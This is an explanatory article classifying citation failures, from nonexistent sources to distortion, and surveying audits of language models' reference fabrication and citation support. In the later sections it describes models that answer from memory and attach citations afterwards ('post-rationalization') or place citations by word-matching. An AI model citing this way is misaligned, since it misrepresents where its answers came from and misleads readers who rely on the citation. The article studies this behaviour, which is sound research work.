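# Degrees of citation failure: from nonexistent sources to subtle misrepresentation

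## What a citation promises and the ways it can fail

A citation is a reference in a text to another work. Scholars, lawyers, journalists and encyclopedia editors use citations to credit earlier authors, direct readers to further material and support their statements with evidence that others can inspect. The claim is the statement that a citation is meant to support. The failures described here do not apply to citations with other purposes, such as naming an opponent or the inventor of a method.

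Citation errors are much older than artificial intelligence. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, notes that early citation research found wrong names, years and page numbers, and even sources that did not exist. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies and estimated that when medical authors refer to a source, they get its content wrong to some degree 16.9% of the time. The review found no improvement since the 1980s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added a steady supply of well-formed references to works that do not exist.

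### Four promises

A writer who cites a work for a claim vouches that the work exists, is the one the writer means, is relevant to the claim, and says what the writer says it does.

Journal rules put much of this in writing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes authors responsible for accurate references in its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025). Authors should also be able to attest that each reference supports the statement it is cited for. The committee advises them to verify references in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, or in the original sources. Authors can use PubMed to confirm that a paper exists and who wrote it, but someone usually has to read the paper to judge whether it supports a particular sentence. The list of changes in the January 2026 revision (ICMJE, 2026) does not include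 the section on references.

Friedman (2023), in *Twelve Principles of Reference and Citation*, is stricter about relevance and holds that the appearance of a word or topic in a source does not by itself justify citing it. On citing the correct work, the blog Publishing Archaeology (2008) passes on guidelines by the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing, with the example of a writer who cites Binford's 1972 work for something Binford wrote in 1965, which names the right author but sends the reader to the wrong work.

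### The graded scale

The promises have a natural order, since a reader must know that a paper exists before checking what it says. A failed citation's grade depends on the first promise it breaks.

A **fabricated source** is a cited work that does not exist. **Misattribution** means crediting a claim, quotation or finding to the wrong work when a reader can identify the right one. An **irrelevant source** is a real work that does not bear on the claim. The remaining grades all break the promise about content. A **silent source** is a real work on the right topic that does not contain the claim. **Partial support** means that the source backs part of the claim and does not address the rest. **Distortion** means misreporting what the source says about the claim, for example by overstating a result, dropping a qualifier or reversing the finding.

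A **corrupted reference**, like a fabricated one, is a bibliographic error. It refers to an identifiable real work but gives the wrong authors, title, year, venue or identifier (a code, such as a DOI, that leads to one particular paper). The evidence for the claim may be good, but the reader has trouble finding it.

An invented example can be used to compare the grades. Suppose that Okafor and Lind published a trial of "drug X" in 2021. The drug lowered systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) over 12 weeks in 400 adults under 60. Their paper does not mention strokes or compare drug X with older drugs. Suppose also that Reyes published a study of the drug's side effects in 2018 that did not measure blood pressure.

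| Grade | Claim in the citing text | Work cited | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound citation | Drug X lowered systolic pressure by 5 mmHg over 12 weeks in adults under 60. | Okafor and Lind, 2021 | Nothing |
| Fabricated source | The same | Okafor and Brandt, "Sustained control of hypertension with drug X", 2022 | There is no such paper. |
| Corrupted reference (beside the scale) | The same | Okafor and Lind, 2012, in the wrong journal | The trial is real; the year and journal are wrong. |
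| Misattribution | The same | Reyes, 2018 | The result comes from Okafor and Lind. |
| Irrelevant source | Waiting times for heart surgery have grown since 2015. | Okafor and Lind, 2021 | A drug trial has no bearing on waiting times. |
| Silent source | Drug X causes fewer headaches than older blood-pressure drugs. | Okafor and Lind, 2021 | The right drug, but the paper makes no such comparison. |
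| Partial support | Drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg over 12 weeks and prevents strokes. | Okafor and Lind, 2021 | The trial backs the first half only. |
| Distortion | Drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg in adults of every age. | Okafor and Lind, 2021 | The trial enrolled nobody aged 60 or over. |

In the failures up to and including misattribution, the claim is accurate but the reference is wrong. From the irrelevant source onwards, the reference is correct, and the problem is the claim the writer cites it for. The distorted claim could also report a fall of 15 mmHg, for example, or a rise.

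### What it takes to find each error

An existence check establishes whether the cited work is real and correctly described. A reader who searches for Okafor and Brandt's title finds nothing. Searching for the corrupted reference brings up the real trial, and comparing the details shows that the citation has the wrong year and journal. The check doesn't require reading the paper, and software can do most of it.

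Failing to find a cited source does not quite prove that it doesn't exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used a program to match AI-written references against three scholarly databases. Naser then ran a web search on 75 references that the program had classed as hallucinated, and 8 turned out to be real. A dead web link is even weaker evidence, because pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They class a dead link as stale if it has an archived copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

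The other grades need a support check, which means reading the cited work to see whether it backs the claim. How much reading depends on the grade. The title or abstract is enough to show that a drug trial has nothing to do with waiting times. The silent source takes more work, because the reader has to go through the whole paper to be sure that older drugs never come up. The paper is on the right topic, so it is easy to stop reading too soon. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of language models on legal citations, notes that a court case can share a proposition's legal vocabulary and factual setting without supporting it. Some of the test's planted errors change only the pinpoint, the exact page or paragraph a legal citation points to. The cited case is still the right one, so only a reader who compares the page with the proposition will notice the error.

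A reader can find partial support by splitting the claim at the "and" and looking for each half in the paper. To catch a distortion, the reader has to compare the size and direction of the claimed result, and the people it applies to, with what the paper reports. Distortions can be small. Baethge and Jergas relay a case in which a writer referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

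Confirming a misattribution takes a second search, because reading Reyes shows that the 5 mmHg result is missing but not where it came from. A related practice is secondary quotation, in which a writer cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. According to Baethge and Jergas, many researchers count this as an error, partly because the review's authors then get credit for other people's data.

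The existence check and the support check can give very different results for the same citations. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations from three AI agents answering unsolved biomedical questions. The agents were programs that search databases over several rounds before answering. Only 0.7% of the identifiers led nowhere, but a judge model estimated that 15.9% of those that led to a real paper led to one that did not support the claim. A judge model is a language model that grades whether a source supports a claim, given the claim and some or all of the source. The estimate depends on the judge, and a second model's estimate was 10.6%.

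Auditors often summarize how well citations support claims with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim.

### How language models produce citations

A language model can cite from memory or from retrieved pages. *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical answers, calls citing from memory parametric, because it relies on the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. It calls citing from retrieved pages non-parametric.

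A model citing from memory builds a reference the way it builds any sentence, one word or piece of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. References follow rigid templates, as *GhostCite* points out, so the form is easy to imitate whether or not the work exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that manual inspection of such references found real-sounding surnames from the right field recombined into teams that match no actual paper, respected venues paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each detail looks right by itself, as in the invented Okafor and Brandt paper, which has one real surname and a title that somebody might well have used. Recent works are harder to recall than classics, presumably because fewer training texts mention them. All ten models in Naser's audit, which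 worked without retrieval, did worse when asked for recent references than for seminal ones.

Half-remembered references make it hard to tell a fabricated source from a corrupted reference. Naser sorted the unconfirmed references by their resemblance to indexed works. Of these, 58.3% were probably real papers with details slightly wrong, 31% were garbled versions of real titles, and only 6.0% resembled no indexed work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) similarly separates details within a single reference that have no source from those that belong to another real paper or another version of the same one. A workable rule is to call the reference corrupted if its details, taken together, still identify one real work, and to call the source fabricated if they don't.

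With retrieval, a model writes its answer from pages that a search tool has fetched, and its citations copy existing addresses or records, so there is little left to invent. But the model still has to match each claim to a page that supports it, and fetching the page doesn't guarantee that. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited research reports from web searches, then checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check on facts. That check is pass or fail, so it counts a page that doesn't mention the claimed fact the same as a page the model distorted.

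Search and database tools do not eliminate fabrication. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems with search, all from 2025 or earlier, had probably never existed. GLM-5.1, one of Jeong's three agents, had database tools but still invented clinical trial identifiers, which it gave "based on training knowledge".

A model that has a search tool also may not use it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Even a model that has the pages may answer from memory and add a citation afterwards. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. If a model still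 gave the original fact, it was relying on memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, and all but the two smallest models put citations on at least 89% of those claims.

Outside such an experiment, the page will often agree with what the model remembered, and the citation will pass as sound on every grade of the scale. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but not faithful, because the page supports the claim but the model did not rely on it. The distinction matters to a reader who takes the citation as a record of where the answer came from, but not to one who only wants to know whether the page supports the claim.

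### Where the scale strains

A citation can fail in more than one way at once. In one of Jeong's traces, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The agent had named the right trial in its text, so the origin of the figure is identifiable and the citation counts as a misattribution. The eye study is just as clearly an irrelevant source, and the citation is arguably also a corrupted reference, since only the identifier was wrong. Recording only the first failure simplifies the count but hides the others. Studies in Baethge and Jergas's review that counted every error found an average of 1.15 per faulty quotation, but many other studies counted only the first.

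The vaccine figure was also roughly correct. The scale grades the link between a claim and its source, so a true claim can have a bad citation, and a claim faultlessly cited to a mistaken paper can be false.

Whether a citation is a misattribution depends on where the claim really comes from, which is a fact outside both the citing text and the cited work. A reader who has only Reyes's paper will call the invented citation a silent source, but will call it a misattribution after coming across Okafor and Lind. Two careful auditors can therefore grade the same citation differently if one knows the literature better.

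Partial support can be just as hard to distinguish from distortion. "Prevents strokes" is a separate assertion, and the trial supports the sentence without it. "Adults of every age" stretches the finding itself, so it counts as a distortion, but an auditor could also split that claim into one about adults under 60 and one about everyone else.

The grades follow the order in which citations are checked, not how much harm each failure does. A made-up reference for a true finding about a drug may still leave the reader with a correct belief, while a real reference whose finding has been reversed could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug to the wrong patient. Jeong offers the untested hypothesis that a working link to the wrong paper may be more dangerous than an obvious fabrication because readers are more inclined to trust it.

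## How typologies divide and rank citation errors

Researchers who audit citations seldom need every grade of the scale, and most have devised labels for their own task. Those who evaluate language models with search tools usually start from a page the model has retrieved and check whether it supports the sentence, while researchers checking bibliographies start from a list of references and check whether the works exist. Percentages reported under different sets of labels can therefore measure quite different things, even when the labels share a word.

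### Labels for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support with a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which later researchers have refined. An annotator judges whether a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, where P is a set of source passages and s is a sentence that a program has written, read as of a time t. The definition includes a time because the truth of some sentences, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", depends on when they are read. The annotator also has to interpret each sentence in context, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a statement about Harrison's age when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

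A passage can support a claim without stating it. One that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim that he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues also give a harder example, in which a passage lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The annotator must add up the figures, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions. Someone who won't do all that would call the passage a silent source, so the grade depends a little on how much reasoning the auditor is willing to do.

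AIS has one verdict for every claim that its source doesn't fully support. If a trial shows only that drug X lowers blood pressure, the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes fails, and so does the claim that it raises blood pressure.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) graded support as full, partial or none, according to *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Yue and colleagues sorted citations by type instead, because they thought developers could correct errors more easily if the labels showed what had gone wrong. A citation is *attributable* if the reference fully supports the answer, *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information to validate the answer, and *contradictory* if the two conflict. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023)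 presents these three classes as a refinement of the earlier yes-or-no labels.

Yue and colleagues' example of a contradiction is an answer that puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and cites a page that gives 3.81%. Their extrapolatory examples include both relevant sources that lack the fact and irrelevant sources. In one, the answer gives a petrol price for California and cites a news report on petrol prices that doesn't contain the figure. In another, the answer names the apostle who had a thorn in his side and cites an encyclopedia article on thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet. To make such cases in bulk, they replaced the right passage with a retrieved page that lacked the answer. An automated checker might do well on some of these by noticing that the page is on the wrong topic, even if it is bad at recognising a relevant page that lacks the fact.

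*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal answers from language models, proposes a newer set of seven labels, with separate ones for partial support and for sources that don't address the claim. *Direct* support means that the source states the proposition, and *inferential* support means that the proposition follows by a stated legal inference, for example from a definition. *Partial* support means that the source backs a narrower proposition, or only one of the conditions that the claim requires. *No address* means that the source is on topic but doesn't address the proposition, and *contradiction* has its ordinary meaning. The remaining two labels have no counterpart on the scale. A source is *out of scope* if it doesn't apply because of jurisdiction, date, legal status or the stage of the case, and a question is *unsettled* if reasonable authorities conflict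 or none controls.

### Labels for references

Researchers who study invented references have mostly classified the reference without examining the claim it is attached to. Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024) observed that recent work on citations recommended by language models had concentrated on whether the titles and authors were accurate, and they added a preliminary look at relevance. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, sort machine-written references into valid, partially valid and hallucinated. "Partially valid" describes the bibliographic record, not partial support for a claim, and even a "valid" reference may not support the claim it is attached to.

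In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) propose a three-level Fabrication Severity Stack for examiners of computing dissertations. Level 1 is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Level 2 is a reference that mixes correct details with made-up ones. Level 3 is an accurate reference to a real work whose text doesn't support the claim. Their examples of Level 3 include selective quotation and misattributed findings.

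Each level has its own check. The examiner looks up every reference, then compares its details with an index such as Crossref or PubMed, and finally reads the cited passage or abstract for a sample of the references that pass the first two checks. The authors recommend favouring citations for the dissertation's central claims in this sample, because reading takes much longer than looking up references.

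They tried the first two checks on 100 citations from student bibliographies, in which they had planted ten Level 1 errors and ten Level 2 errors. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent works and several of the references with corrupted details. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine of the ten nonexistent works, missing one whose title closely resembled a real publication's. The pilot included no Level 3 errors, so it did not test how well the workflow would find a distorted source.

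### How the labels line up

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the drug X errors in the example above. Distortion has two rows because three of the five schemes divide it.

| Grade | AIS | Full, partial or no support | Attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory | Legal support labels | Severity Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Fails, with no passage to test | No separate label | No separate label | Fails a separate existence check | Level 1 |
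| Corrupted reference | Outside the test | Outside the test | Outside the test | Depends on how strict the existence check is | Level 2 |
| Misattribution | Fails | None | Extrapolatory | No address | Level 3 |
| Irrelevant source | Fails | None | Extrapolatory | No exact label; fails on relevance | Level 3 |
| Silent source | Fails | None | Extrapolatory | No address | Level 3 |
| Partial support | Fails | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partial | Level 3 |
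| Distortion: stretched to adults of every age | Fails | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partial | Level 3 |
| Distortion: result reversed | Fails | None | Contradictory | Contradiction | Level 3 |

The "no support" category includes the drug trial cited for hospital waiting times, the trial cited for a headache comparison it never made, and the trial reported backwards. A developer who learns only that a fifth of a system's citations have no support can't tell whether better search would help. It would if the pages are irrelevant, but not if the pages are good and the model has misreported them.

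Yue and colleagues' classes separate the reversed result from the other errors, but their extrapolatory class covers five rows of the table. It includes the claim about adults of every age because the trial enrolled nobody over 60 and therefore has no result for older people that could contradict the claim. The legal labels classify the same claim as partial support because the trial supports a narrower version of it. So an auditor who uses the legal definition to count partial support will include many overstatements that the scale treats as distortions.

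Some fields have their own typologies. Medical auditors divide quotation errors into major and minor, and the legal test LePhantomCite has five error types. There are also categories for errors in court filings and in papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### Difficulty, harm and blame

Ali and Elawady call their levels a measure of severity but define them by how hard each kind of error is to detect. An examiner who used the levels to judge severity would treat an overgeneralised summary of a real paper (Level 3) as a worse offence than a paper the student had made up (Level 1). Ranking errors by difficulty of detection, by harm or by blame often produces different orders.

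One sentence in a review of blood-pressure drugs might correctly state that drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg but cite a nonexistent paper by Okafor and Brandt. Another might state that drug X *raises* it by 5 mmHg and cite a real trial by Okafor and Lind.

The made-up paper is easier to detect than the reversal, because checking whether it exists is enough. Finding the reversal requires opening the trial report, though probably reading no further than the abstract. Confirming that a source doesn't address the claim can require reading the whole paper. Errors therefore don't get steadily harder to detect along the scale. The last grade includes both reversed headline results, which are among the quicker content errors to spot, and dropped qualifiers, which even a careful reader may miss.

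Ranking the errors by harm gives the opposite order, since only the second sentence could lead a doctor to take a patient off a treatment that works. Much of the harm depends on the claim, and a fabricated source for a dangerous dose would be worse than a reversed finding that nobody acts on.

Blame depends on how the error came about, which readers usually can't tell from the text. The writer may have invented Okafor and Brandt or pasted a chatbot's reference without looking it up. The reversal may be deliberate or the result of a misread minus sign. Corrupted references are a particularly poor guide to conduct. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct* points out that reference managers, the programs that store and format citations, sometimes import wrong details from web pages, and that Mendeley has described fixing a bug that showed the same references across different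 browser tabs. Google Scholar has also listed papers generated with a language model. If a student cites one of those in good faith, the citation will pass an existence check even though the paper is untrustworthy.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* describes a letter whose signatories argue that researchers who use generated text must remain responsible for every claim in it. This principle prevents researchers from excusing an error by blaming the model, but it does not settle whether careless authors should be treated the same as dishonest ones.

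### Is a misused source also a fabrication?

Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture, argued in 2026 that "misaligned citations" are a form of fabrication. If she is right, the distinction between fabricated sources and the later grades matters less than the scale implies. There is a reasonable case for her view, since a writer who cites a trial for a headache comparison asserts that the trial made that comparison. If it didn't, somebody has made up evidence, even though the trial is real. A reader who relies on the citation is misled about the evidence whether the source is invented or real.

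Gibson (2026) comes close to the same view in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, an essay for the Prindle Institute. Gibson discusses a medical-ethics commentary in which a critic, Arandjelović, found fabricated citations and references that did not support their claims. Gibson treats both as damaging the trust that academic publishing depends on, and doesn't rank one above the other.

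The best argument against calling misused sources "fabrications" is that the word describes how an error arose, and people can misuse a source innocently. If a cited paper doesn't exist, and the reference isn't a garbled version of a real one, that is good evidence that whoever cited it never opened it. A real paper that fails to support a claim is much weaker evidence of this, because people misread, misremember and oversimplify papers they have read. The misquotations that Baethge and Jergas counted in medicine come largely from articles written before chatbots existed. Calling all of those errors fabrications would leave no separate word for inventing a source, which is rarer.

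The reply doesn't cover every case. When a writer or a model attaches a real title to a sentence unread because it sounds right, the connection is invented, much as a fake title is. Rettberg's word fits that citation well, but it fits badly when an author has read the trial and overstated it. The two can look identical on the page, so an auditor can record that the source doesn't address the claim or has been distorted, but usually can't record that the support was fabricated.

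*On citations AI and not reading* (2025), an essay written before Rettberg's argument, proposes a different common cause. It argues that the core problem is people citing material they have not read, and that AI is secondary. This would explain why invented and misused works appear in the same manuscripts, and would make both errors negligent unless there is evidence of something worse.

### Sources without the necessary authority

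All the grades concern whether the source backs the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that in law, a source must also have the authority the claim needs. A blog post, a dissenting opinion and a controlling statute can contain the same sentence without justifying the same legal advice.

They call the missing relation *warrant*. It holds between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim is warranted if the authority exists, supports the proposition, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. The scale already covers existence and support. The other conditions are largely new, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures.

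Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but a neighbouring provision, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who trusted the answer on day 35 might give up an appeal they could still file.

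An auditor using the scale could catch this error, at least if they knew the person's circumstances. The rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days", but the system stretched it to "your appeal is due in 30 days", which is a distortion. Presenting a dissent as the court's ruling is also a distortion, because it misreports what the document is. An exact quotation from a statute that the legislature has since repealed is harder to place, because all four promises hold and the advice is still wrong.

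So authority amounts to a fifth promise, at least for claims about current law. Taranukhin and Shwartz show that it can be labelled, but not how often systems break it. They wrote six test questions and three answers to each by hand, then labelled the 42 pairs of claim and authority in those 18 answers. They designed the questions so that a real, topical source would be easy to supply but insufficient. Citations that failed the check for warrant therefore passed the checks for existence and topicality.

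Recording authority separately from support is also practical because authority is harder to judge. Two people with the claim and the source in front of them can often agree on whether the source supports the claim. To judge authority, they also need to know what else the law contains. For the harder parts of the grading, Taranukhin and Shwartz call for legally trained reviewers and a frozen copy of the sources as they stood on the relevant date.

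### Right source, wrong route

Wallat and colleagues also challenge the scale by setting three conditions for a *faithful* citation: the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. An audit of support covers only the second condition.

Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany after retrieving two documents, one that says so and one that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cited it, the citation is faithful. The model would produce exactly the same text if it already had the answer from training and then searched for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. If it instead cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is also incorrect, and an ordinary support check will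 find the error.

They tested for the habit in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered real search questions with citations to Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from an answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words) such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model repeated its earlier statement in 936 cases and cited the altered passage for it in 116 of them, or 12%. The share was 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

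These figures are good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence about where its answers come from. A model could answer from the right passage and then attach the wrong citation number. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the statement before they were altered. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. The false-fact test by Abbas and colleagues gets closer to showing where an answer comes from.

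Faithfulness doesn't belong on the scale, and people produce unfaithful citations too. A scholar who knows a result from a lecture, finds a paper whose abstract agrees and cites it without reading further has still given the reader a usable reference. But the method is risky because someone who looks only for agreement has little reason to notice a qualifier later in the paper.

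## Audits of whether the cited work exists

Nonexistent works are the easiest citation failure to count, because auditors can detect them without reading any papers. Researchers have looked for them in references that language models write on request and in the reference lists of published papers. Most of the references that some models give from memory are to nonexistent works, but the estimated share in most large collections of papers is well below 1%. Authors presumably discard many of these references, and they write many others without a model's help.

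Audits of whether cited works exist follow much the same steps. A program extracts each reference, splits it into fields such as authors, title and year, and searches for the title in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scores how closely the best result matches the reference and flags the reference if the score is below a threshold. In the more careful audits, people then search for the flagged works by hand.

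### Setting the threshold

The threshold for matching titles has to allow for some mismatch, because references to real works contain typos, shortened titles and letters garbled in conversion from PDF. *GhostCite* compares titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and accepts a match if the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those written by language models, so the threshold rarely flags an ordinary reference.

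The threshold for counting a reference as hallucinated can greatly change the results. Naser scored references out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counted anything under 80 as hallucinated. About 42% of the 69,557 references from ten models fell below that threshold. With a threshold of 65, the share drops to about 17%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate drops from 56.8% to 22.8%. The ranking also changes, with Kimi K2.5 moving from sixth place to last.

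The looser threshold probably gives a closer estimate of the share of cited works that don't exist. Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it confirmed 71 as real. But Naser used the stricter threshold for the headline rates, which therefore include many real works with damaged references as hallucinated.

### Gaps in the databases

A reference can also fail to match because the databases don't list the work, as is common with websites, technical reports and journals in languages other than English. *GhostCite*'s program checked 2.2 million references from AI and computer-security conferences and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references and found that 51.4% were real academic works, 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were invalid. Counting every flagged reference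 as invalid would therefore have more than tripled the total.

Free reference-checking tools also flag sound references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problem references but also flagged 36 sound ones.

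In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a hundred million references, too many to check by hand, so they estimated the hallucination rate statistically. They measured the share of references that matched nothing in each month from 2020 onwards. The share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they attributed that baseline to typos, parsing errors and unlisted works. They counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed now, the estimate would be 0.4%.

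The subtraction works as long as the ordinary error rate stays the same. If authors began citing more works that databases don't list, the method would count those as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models are responsible, since the excess is larger in subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). The method still can't identify which individual references are fake.

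### References written from memory

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. Naser reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were completely fabricated. Both models are now out of date, but the study set the pattern for later audits.

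*GhostCite* tested 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 by asking each to list 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. A program checked the 331,809 references it could extract and found no matching work for half of them. The share without a match ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 50.9% for GPT-5. The researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and agreed with the program on 98%.

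Models did worst on recent work. The failure rate was 27.6% for references dated 2000 and 98.75% for those dated 2025. Average failure rates also differed by field, at 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference, possibly because the models didn't always use the search.

Naser's audit of March 2026 found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models did not always fabricate less. GPT-5-mini's rate was far below GPT-4o-mini's 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5's was above Haiku 3.5's 48.8%. The audit also points to a simple way to screen references, which is to check whether several models produce the same title, since invented titles tend to vary between models more than real ones. Titles produced by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with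 95.6% for titles produced by three or more.

Rates from different audits are hard to compare. DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 14.2% of references in *GhostCite* and 28.9% in Naser's audit, which covered different fields and scored authors and years as well as titles. At Naser's looser threshold, the model failed on 14.0%.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested more recent models, some released as late as May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Stronger models released since then may well have lower rates.

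The task was probably harder than most requests for a reference. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was a known fabrication, so perhaps no real paper fits the gap. Models were allowed to decline, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 52.1% of the time, which gave it the lowest overall fabrication rate, 10.2%. But 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated, compared with only 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Which model did better depends on how much a user minds getting no reference.

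Models that find the same number of real papers can differ widely in how well they describe them. The table shows Topaz and colleagues' results for three models. A working identifier leads to the paper with the cited title.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier, share of all responses | Correct author list, share of those papers | Every field correct, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
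| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Across all 26 models, citations to real papers with working identifiers had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right authors only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and invented the rest. A reader can still find the paper from its title, so these references are corrupted, not fabricated.

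### Models with search

Online search can give a model real papers to cite, but the model may still get the details wrong. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked three mid-2025 systems with online search for literature on eight research projects. Of the 701 references returned, 3% were to nonexistent papers, and 64% were to real papers but had at least one field wrong, such as the title, year or link. When the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, a 2026 model, they found neither kind of error. This is encouraging, but one project is not enough to estimate an error rate.

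*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* suggests why search doesn't prevent these errors. Models in the study wrote entries in BibTeX, a format for storing references. They searched for 97.4% of the entries, but often found the right paper and then wrote its details from memory instead of copying them. They got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers and 65.0% for recent ones.

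Models almost never invent citations when they choose from a list. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models pick papers to cite from a supplied set. In the first round, works outside the set averaged no more than 1.2% of any model's citations. The average was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited no works outside the set.

Rao and colleagues found rates of invented web addresses ranging from 3% to 13% across two kinds of system. Deep research agents, which search over many rounds and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two such agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%, so the gap may have more to do with Google's product than with deep research in general.

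Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because they count a real page as hallucinated if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never copied it. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question and may have reached more obscure pages than the other systems, so some of its 13.3% could be real pages that have disappeared.

Models can remove most dead links if they check them before answering. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

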